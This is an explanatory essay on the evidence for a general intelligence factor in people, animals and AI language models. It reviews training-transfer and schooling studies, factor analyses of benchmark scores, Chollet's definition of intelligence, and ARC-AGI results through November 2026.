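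Details of a test's procedure can make a species look less able than it is. A monkey that has to remember which of two cups hides food gets a reward half the time by guessing, and many monkeys settle for that. With more hiding places, guessing rarely works, and they remember better. In another case, female marmosets and tamarins seemed better than males at solving problems, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for how attentive the males were.

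Burkart and colleagues recommend leaving tasks such as tool use out of test batteries, because individuals who have practised with tools will do well for reasons unrelated to general ability. This is sensible for measuring a general factor that one already believes in, but it removes tasks on which individuals have specialised. Those tasks are likely to correlate weakly with the rest, so batteries without them will tend to produce larger general factors. Researchers who want to know whether a general factor exists should report results with and without those tasks.

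### Training one ability to improve others

If people have a general ability to learn, exercise might strengthen it. Schools once defended teaching Latin and geometry by saying they trained the mind for everything else. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much more accurate, and then asked them to estimate other sizes and shapes. People improved only about a third to a half as much on these, although the tasks were nearly the same. In another experiment, people practised finding words that contained particular letters, and this helped them little with other letters. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two share specific elements. They tested very few people, but later research has mostly agreed with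 them.

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues revived hopes by reporting that training working memory made people better at reasoning. Participants watched a square jump around a screen while listening to a series of letters, and responded whenever the position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. After up to 19 days of practice, they improved more on a test of pattern reasoning than people who had not trained.

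The result depends heavily on what the control group does. People who spend weeks on a demanding program expect to improve and may try harder on the final test. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues, including Jaeggi, combined 20 studies of this training and estimated a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation in reasoning, or three to four IQ points. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme analysed 145 comparisons from 87 publications. They found that training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the control group had also done some kind of training.

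In 2019, Giovanni Sala and colleagues analyzed earlier meta-analyses of training in chess, music and video games as well as working memory. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero in both children and adults. Burkart and colleagues were more hopeful in 2017, but the reviews they cite on this point date from 2010 to 2012.

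Mice seem to respond better than people to working-memory training. Burkart and colleagues describe an experiment in which it raised the animals' scores on the general factor, mostly by improving their attention. The experiment involved 29 mice, so it needs repeating. Mice may benefit more because they get little stimulation in the laboratory, while people exercise their attention all day.

### What schooling improves

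Years of school are a much bigger dose of training than weeks of memory exercises, and they do raise IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. It isn't enough to compare people who stayed in school for longer with people who left early, because brighter children tend to stay. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used three kinds of study that try to get around this:

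| Kind of study | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Adjusts for an earlier test score | 1.2 |
| Compares people before and after a law lengthened schooling | 2.1 |
| Compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The last figure is probably the highest because the children took the tests soon after the lessons. The gains appeared in every broad type of ability the studies measured, and some were still detectable in old age.

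If schooling raises IQ scores, it could be improving something general or a number of skills that the tests happen to include. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary, 2015) compared these possibilities with data from 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten different tests at about 70. A model in which education affected only individual tests fitted the data better than one in which it affected the later scores only through *g*, or one in which it affected both *g* and some individual tests.

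This agrees with the training studies, since arithmetic lessons can be expected to help with the arithmetic in an IQ test. But it is a single study of one generation, most of whom left school at about the same age. Its interpretation also depends on what *g* is. If *g* only summarises overlapping abilities, schooling could improve many of them without the gains following the pattern of *g*'s loadings.

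### Why weak transfer doesn't rule out a capacity to learn

The training studies are strong evidence against a general mental skill that people can improve by practising one thing and then use for everything. They are much weaker evidence against a general capacity to learn. Suppose it takes someone 500 hours to learn chess well and 3,000 hours to learn the violin. If practising one doesn't help with the other, learning both takes the full 3,500 hours, but the person can still learn both.

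The participants in the failed studies did learn. They got much better at the memory exercises, which resemble nothing humans faced during their evolution, and the participants who estimated areas in the 1901 study got better at judging rectangles. Most of what they learned was useful only for the task they practiced.

Weak transfer is some evidence against Yudkowsky's conclusion. If unrelated fields share a lot of mental work, practice in one should also be practice for the others. He could answer that everyday life already exercises the shared processes so much that 20 more hours make no difference, or that practice mostly adds knowledge without changing those processes. Both answers are plausible, and the experiment with mice fits the first. But if either is right, the training studies can't support his view, and the evidence for shared work has to come from somewhere else.

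A better experiment would teach the same people newly invented skills from several fields, without favouring skills that humans are likely to master. If human learning depends on specialised mechanisms, people should learn quickly when a task resembles an ancestral problem and fail at similarly complex tasks that don't. If human learning is general, people should learn unfamiliar tasks more slowly at first but rarely fail to learn them. Researchers could also give people a second task that occupies their attention while they learn. If this impairs learning in every field, learning in those fields probably relies on some of the same mental processes.

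An experiment to separate individual ability from culture would need to have some people learn alone and others learn from a teacher, and give apes as many hours of practice as the humans. Even the people who learned alone would already have language and years of schooling.

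## Whether AI models show a general factor

AI researchers also give test batteries to machines, mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of human writing to predict what comes next in a text. To look for a general factor, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They then correlate the models' scores on each benchmark with their scores on the others. As with people, the result describes differences within a group, not how capable any member is.

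Samples of AI models differ from samples of people in several ways. Anyone can download certain models, train one a little further and publish it under a new name, so a sample may contain hundreds of closely related models. Developers decide what their models learn, often with particular benchmarks in mind. Models also improve so quickly that a sample covering a few years mixes very weak models with very strong ones.

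### The first two studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made what they believed was the first analysis of this kind. The team included Andrew Conway, who had helped develop process overlap theory, and José Hernández-Orallo. The sample was 29 models with scores on 34 tasks, and the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, according to Kearns's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

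Burnell and colleagues described three factors rather than a single general one. They called them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next words of a text). But comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so a psychologist used to hierarchies of ability might well have added a general factor above these three. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with so few AI models.

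They found that models with instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to fit on a single scale.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Their twelve tests covered academic and professional subjects, reading, common sense and arithmetic. The correlations between the tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between tests given to people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

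Measurement error explains part of the difference between models and people. Several of these tests have more than a thousand questions, and models don't get tired, so the typical reliability was 0.97. If human subtests have a reliability of 0.8, Spearman's correction raises the human correlation from 0.475 to about 0.59, still well below the models' 0.73.

The tests were also more alike than those in a human battery. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and three of those nine took at least some of their questions from the same elementary mathematics section. No test involved shapes or pictures. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the factor, but point out that even the verbal parts of Wechsler's battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

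Below the general factor, the models' abilities weren't structured much like people's. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four of the broad abilities from the human hierarchy but found only one other factor, which combined knowledge and reading. They had classed two arithmetic tests and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, as tests of fluid reasoning. But HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the arithmetic tests, and at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classed as a reading test.

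In their 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Gignac and Szodorai had already argued that language models may show only achievement, because intelligence requires solving new problems and a model's training data may have included similar ones. The 2024 study did not resolve whether models show intelligence or only achievement.

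Gignac and Szodorai also proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should mean a positive manifold among AI systems, that is, positive correlations between their scores on different tests, however weak or strong the systems are. This definition would bring AI researchers' vocabulary into line with psychology, but artificial general intelligence would then disappear if every model became equally good at everything.

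### Three later samples

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm, working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces, and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The correlations between tasks were all positive, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaging 0.64.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A standard check on the number of factors indicated one, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

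Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used far fewer models but followed them over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which were MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

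| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Two are shares of the variance the factors explain rather than of the total variance, and Krakauer's is high partly because he used principal components and only five tests. But every study that looked for a dominant factor found one, and it was stronger than *g* usually is in people.

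### Model size and release date

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Size has no close equivalent in people, and it predicts scores on most benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so it could account for about 29% of the differences between models on that factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

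Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. When he adjusted every task for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlations in human test batteries.

Kearns's other evidence is weaker than he suggests. An ordinary factor analysis gave him one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. His preferred analysis gave two large factors, at 41% and 36%, and a smaller one at 14%. He took this as a sign that the dominant factor had been an illusion. But the preferred analysis also includes model size and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, he got almost the same result, with factors at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve accounts for most of the change. He also let his factors correlate, and correlated factors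 can have a general factor above them, as Thurstone discovered.

Another of his experiments suggests that something besides size links a model's results across tasks. He left out one task at a time and predicted the best models' results on it. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Predictions from the models' results on the other 18 tasks had errors of 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with his own method. If size were the only link, the other 18 results should not have helped so much. Those results may still reflect scale in a broader sense, because the number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model learned from or how good that text was.

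Release date can produce correlations in a similar way. Suppose an old generation of models averages 30% on every benchmark and a new generation averages 70%. Within each generation, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points and are uncorrelated with scores on the others. If we pool equal numbers of old and new models, any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.94.

Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With it removed, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. With five benchmarks, these shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.87 and 0.71.

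A straight line may not remove all of the effect of release date, since progress was faster in some years than in others. Models released at the same time also differ in size, because developers often sell a large, expensive version and a small, cheap one. Nobody has controlled for size, date and family relationships together in one large sample, so we don't know how strong the factor would be without them.

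### Whether the factor is weakening

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a second analysis. He divided the models into four periods and looked at four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

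Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest when all developers took the same approach, training bigger models on more text. He thinks it weakened when some developers began to specialise, for example in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The last figure provides almost no evidence, because chance correlations are very large with only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer says he can't test the result for this period.

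The 92% figure is based on eight models and the 80% figure on seven. Even if the drop is real, specialisation may not be the cause. By mid-2024 the best models were getting close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, which left less room for their scores to differ. A narrower range of scores would by itself lower the correlations, as it does among people of similar ability.

### Specialisation beneath the factor

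Krakauer also claims that the general factor hides specialised abilities. He subtracted the first component from the scores of the 19 models and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concluded that, apart from the general factor, models gain in one ability by losing in another.

The average doesn't support this conclusion, because subtracting the first component would produce that average in almost any data. Krakauer doesn't make the following calculation, but it uses only his figures. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, from 0.44 to 0.46 (five exactly equal weights would each be 1/√5, or 0.447). If the weights are equal, removing the component means subtracting each model's average standardised score from each of its five standardised scores, so the five remainders for any model add up to zero.

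Since the remainders add up to zero for every model, their sum has no variance. The variance of a sum is the total of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, and five benchmarks make ten pairs:

5*v* + 20*c* = 0

Here *v* is the average variance of the remainders and *c* is their average covariance, so *c* is −*v*/4. If the five variances are about equal, the average correlation is −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found. Any five benchmarks with equal weights would give this average, whether or not the models had specialised. With ten benchmarks, the average correlation would be −1/9.

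If the benchmarks shared nothing but the general factor, all ten correlations should lie near −0.25, though with 19 models chance would typically move them by about 0.2. But MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. Chance is unlikely to produce such a wide spread. Krakauer calls MATH and GPQA Diamond a reasoning group, and GSM8K and HumanEval an execution group, meaning tasks that mainly require carrying out steps.

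But the first pair is also the harder one, and a difference in difficulty can look like specialisation. Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong model differ in only one ability. They score 40%, 85% and 95% on an easy benchmark, and 5%, 20% and 70% on a hard one. The middling model is above average on the easy benchmark and below average on the hard one. After we subtract the first component, it will look like a specialist in easy tasks, although it just has a middling amount of the one ability. In the scores that remain, easy benchmarks will correlate positively with each other and negatively with hard ones.

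Krakauer's significance tests can't settle the matter either. They never detected a second component, but on the five benchmarks they could not have detected one. He required the second component to have a variance above 1.48, a level it reached in only 5% of randomly shuffled tables. The total variance of five benchmarks is 5, and the first component accounted for 4.5, which left 0.5 for the other four combined.

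One could check for real specialisation by comparing benchmarks of equal difficulty from different subjects. If models still fell into groups by subject, difficulty could not explain the grouping.

### Tests from outside the usual benchmarks

Haznitrama and colleagues built a battery called NeuroCognition from three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, models solved pattern puzzles like Raven's. In the second, they searched boxes for hidden tokens and lost marks for reopening boxes they should have ruled out. In the third, they sorted cards by a rule that they had to work out from feedback and that changed without warning. Ten models from major developers took all three tests in text and picture versions.

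The models' overall score on this battery correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. Developers had less reason to optimize for these tests than for the standard benchmarks, so the result suggests that the general factor extends beyond the tests they compete on. With only ten models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.97.

The picture version of the pattern puzzles hardly correlated with the benchmark average (0.09), which is surprising because many psychologists consider such puzzles the purest measure of *g* in people. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but the main reason may be that the models see poorly, so the picture puzzles mostly test their vision rather than their reasoning. The models did better with text than with pictures on all three tests. People did better with pictures on the puzzles.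 They solved 81% of the picture version in an earlier study, while nine people who tried the text version solved about 44%.

People rarely made mistakes in the box search once they could see the full history of their moves, which suggests that remembering was the hard part for them. Several models were also given their full history and still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. When Haznitrama and colleagues added a text description that contained no new information, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99.

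Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did well and badly on roughly the same parts of the battery as people did. For the other eight, the correlation with human difficulty was close to zero or negative. So although people and models both have a general factor, it may not summarise the same abilities in both.

### One number for a whole model

If models' scores on different benchmarks are as closely correlated as these studies suggest, a single number should describe a model fairly well. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can therefore be compared on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks,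 as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

Epoch's Greg Burnham found a large general component in benchmark scores and a smaller second one, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. Models high in Claudiness were good at carrying out long tasks with software tools but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Two models with the same index score can therefore be good at different things. Burnham also pointed out that the scores alone don't show whether results on different benchmarks correlate because skills carry over from one task to another or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once.

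An index of performance can be useful whether or not AI models show a general factor. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure a model's generality directly, as its average performance over the range of tasks it is likely to be given, instead of trying to measure an intelligence inside it. They would also look at how its success falls as tasks get harder. As evidence, they note that the models that ranked higher on Chollet's ARC puzzles, which many people treat as a test of intelligence, were not always the ones whose answers people preferred on LMArena, a website where users vote between two models.

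The proposal describes breadth without assuming a cause, as an economic index does, but someone still has to choose and weight the tasks. As with people, that choice hardly affects the ranking where the tests agree. It matters more for tests such as the picture puzzles.

### Where the correlation argument is stronger for AI

In models, as in people, choosing tests whose scores correlate can't make unrelated abilities correlate. There is also good evidence that benchmark scores correlate even when nobody chose the benchmarks for that reason. BIG-Bench Hard draws its tasks from BIG-bench, a collection to which about 450 people contributed. It kept tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, a rule unrelated to whether scores on the tasks correlate. Kearns still found only positive correlations.

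But the choice of tests can make the factor look larger, and AI researchers have been less careful about this than psychologists. Most AI benchmarks are written questions with short answers that a computer can mark, and few test batteries for people are so uniform. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, as Terman had done with his tasks.

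The more important difference is that AI developers can rebuild the models they test, and Krakauer notes that they optimise them for known benchmarks. Psychologists can choose their tests but can't rebuild the people who take them. Suppose twenty companies each sell a package of ten separate programs, such as one for chess, one for translation and one for tax returns, and richer companies write better programs of every kind. If a company's wealth accounts for half the variance in quality on each task, the tasks will correlate at 0.5 and the first component will account for 55% of the variance. Yet the ten programs in a package share no code, and the correlations come from the companies' budgets, which aren't part of the packages.

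A language model uses the same network to answer every question, but it could still learn separately from mathematics problems, computer code and medical text. A developer with more money can buy more of all three, and scores on all the benchmarks could then rise together without a single ability behind them. This explanation is much stronger for AI than the equivalent one is for people, because few people spend their whole education preparing for every part of an IQ test.

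Shared training text could have a similar effect. Most developers start from largely the same internet text, and a model that has learned from more of it will know more history, law and chemistry. Some of that text may also contain benchmark questions and their answers. In Thomson's terms, models would differ in how many independent elements they had picked up from the text.

Kearns mentions another possible kind of selection, in which companies release only the models that do well in their own tests. This would probably work in the opposite direction. If a company accepts any model with a high enough total score, a model that is weak at mathematics has to be strong elsewhere to be released. This makes the correlations among released models weaker or even negative, just as selection for military training may have hidden correlations in Guilford's data.

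Larger size, more money and more training text could raise a model's scores by improving a common ability. A larger network, for example, might be better at noticing patterns of every kind, which would raise its scores on every benchmark. The correlations between benchmarks would look the same if these factors improved each skill separately. AI developers can investigate this with an experiment that is impossible with people. They can make identical copies of a model, train each copy on a different subject, and see whether its results in the other subjects improve.

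## Whether AI systems can learn tasks they were not trained for

A model that does well on many benchmarks has breadth across those benchmarks, but its scores don't show how it got its skills. Suppose two people get 90% in a Portuguese exam, one who grew up in Lisbon and one who started learning six weeks ago. Only the second has shown a gift for languages, but their marks are the same. Most AI models are more like the person from Lisbon, because their developers trained them on huge amounts of text about the subjects in the benchmarks. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on tasks they were not trained for.

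### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet builds his definition of intelligence on this distinction. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a particular task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. A programmer can write the principles of good chess into a program or let it practise on millions of games. Either way, the program may play very well and still play badly if somebody changes the rules.

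He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Without some refinements, his formula is:

intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the range, of (value × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Value is how much we care about doing the task well. Difficulty is how much the task's situations differ from those the system practised on. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had before it started, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while practising.

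Suppose two programs learn the same new card games to the same standard, and each game has a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6. The first program starts with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needs 0.2 of experience, so its intelligence is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second starts with 0.5 and needs 0.7, so its intelligence is 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.7), or 0.5. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent as the second. A program that has practised every position it will meet in noughts and crosses scores zero, however well it plays, because the game then has a difficulty of zero.

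Chollet's definition of intelligence is close to general learning capacity, but it also counts speed. A creature that could learn any task but took a thousand years over each would have very little intelligence under this definition, despite its enormous learning capacity.

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Another problem is how to count the text that language models learned from. A model that works out a new game in ten moves has already processed a vast amount of text, much of it about games, and looks less efficient once that text is counted. But people also start a new game with a childhood of play behind them and a brain shaped by evolution. Chollet's practical answer is to use tasks that require very little prior knowledge, and only knowledge that nearly everyone has.

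### Human abilities as a checklist

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a different approach. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure it, they took ten categories from the hierarchy of human abilities that most psychologists use, gave each category 10 points, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. Their scores for two OpenAI models, from 2023 and 2025, were:

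| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now out of date, but the design is still instructive. It measures breadth and mostly leaves out learning. The parts closest to learning something new are storing memories (10 points), discovering the rule behind a set of examples (4 points) and working out an unstated rule from feedback (1 point). GPT-5 got 2 of those 15 points and 55 of the other 85. A system could in principle score 90% without being able to remember anything it had learned that day.

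The totals also depend on weighting the categories equally, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would point out is a choice. If storing memories counted for half of the total and the other nine categories split the rest evenly, GPT-5 would score 32%. If we left out vision, hearing and speed, it would score 63%.

The range argument applies to this test more directly than to most. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately list abilities that well-educated people frequently have, so such people will do well on it and machines get no credit for anything people can't do. This is reasonable for measuring how human-like a machine is, but it would be circular to use the same test to show that humans are general. The categories also come from studies of how people differ, and Ilić and Gignac found that the scores of AI models didn't group into the same categories.

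### The ARC puzzles

Chollet created ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test how well people and machines handle problems they have not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

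People find most of these puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the hidden set scored 97% and 98%. The puzzles were very hard for computers for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and language models did poorly even as they were trained on more text. Rapid progress began with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o3. Chollet (2025) concluded in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale training on existing data had "plateaued on true generalization".

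ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By July 2026 the best models solved more than 97% of ARC-AGI-1 and more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, doubts that these scores come from reasoning alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The test puzzles would then no longer be very new to the model. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses this colour code, but nobody had told the model about the code or that the puzzle came from ARC. This shows that the model's training included ARC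 data, but not how much the data helped.

The puzzles are also rather alike. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that every ARC puzzle must have a single correct solution, and that solving one means finding the simplest rule that fits the examples. Many real problems have several good solutions or none, so a system could get very good at this kind of puzzle and still be poor at handling unfamiliar problems in general.

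### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and may press a key, click on a cell or undo the last move. The player gets no explanation of the goal or the controls and must work out both, and use what they learned on the easy early levels to get through the later ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

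A player's score depends on the number of actions they take. If a typical successful human needed *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needed *a*, the AI's score for that level is:

(*h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Beating the human earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline.

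The test counts only actions in the game, so a model isn't penalized for long reasoning between moves or for what it learned in training. In Chollet's formula, the test measures only one part of the denominator, the experience a player needs inside the new game. It relies on simple, wordless games to keep players' prior knowledge roughly equal.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize launched the test with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed all its levels. It sent the other games back to their designers for changes. Many games had six or more successful players, but a game that eight out of ten people failed could still count as one that humans solve, so the 100% figure does not mean that a typical person finishes every game.

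Suppose a game passes if at least two out of ten people finish it. If each person has only a 10% chance of finishing a certain kind of game, about 26% of such games would pass on the first attempt. Humans would "score 100%" on these games even though nine in ten people can't finish them. ARC-AGI-2 had a similar rule, and the people who tried it got only about 60% right on average.

The 100% is therefore the combined score of a group of people, compared with the scores of individual models. A fairer comparison would use the average person's score on the same games, or pool ten models and count a game as solved when at least two of them finish it.

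People also had some practice. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, they tried about nine games in each 90-minute session. By the last game, they had learned from about eight others in the same format that a good way to start is to click on things and watch what happens.

The choice of tasks affects machines differently. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the puzzles as ones that "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans". The published rules for keeping a game in ARC-AGI-3 require that humans succeed at it and that a random player beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation selects against capable machines mostly between versions, by introducing a new kind of test when machines catch up on the old one. It says it wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people.

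This double selection can make two equally broad systems look completely different. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, a person can do 600 of them, and a machine can do a different set of 600. If the two sets overlap only as much as expected by chance, both can do 360 tasks, only the person can do 240, only the machine can do 240, and neither can do the remaining 160. A test that keeps only tasks the person can do will give the person 100% and the machine 60%. If it also drops tasks the machine can do, the machine gets zero. Selecting tasks that the machine can do and the person can't would reverse the result.

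The low AI scores at the test's launch were good evidence that people could do some things that machines could not, but poor evidence that people have greater breadth. A high AI score on the same test is harder to dismiss, because the test's designers expected machines to fail its tasks.

### Scores from March to November 2026

At launch, every model scored below 1%. The foundation first compared the AI with the second-best of ten human players, but later used the median of those who finished each level. In the revised table, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Slow play alone cannot explain a score this low. An AI must stop when it reaches five times the human baseline for actions, so any level it finishes scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. To average 0.50%, Opus 4.6 must have finished no more than an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

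The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Some of the earlier failure came from the way ARC Prize ran the test. Its original harness, the software that connects a model to the test, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI kept this reasoning and condensed long histories to fit in the model's memory, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested.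 But in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general features available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for keeping and condensing its reasoning. Depending on how much reasoning Astra was set to do, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but they were all above 96% with the other. Its scores with the standard harness apparently depended largely on how well it could take notes.

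Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the 99.9% score depended on proprietary software. This is a good reason not to compare the score with other companies' scores on the standard harness. But the second harness seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since a person playing a game can remember what they were thinking a move ago.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even after AI learned to finish the games. But in ARC Prize's own test with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so the comparison, if anything, favored people. People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them less than $18 a game, while the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the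 55 games in the set.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in early November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. The list doesn't identify the harness used for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 is the higher of the two.

### Whether the models learned or came prepared

When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. ARC Prize did not agree. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Results on a hundred small games can't establish that ability, even if all the games are new to the player.

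It is also unclear how new the games were to the AI systems. The games in the private set were secret and deliberately different from the public ones, but the format was public. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates a preview to July 2025, and anyone could play the public games from March 2026. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games, giving it preparation that a person who comes to a testing centre doesn't have.

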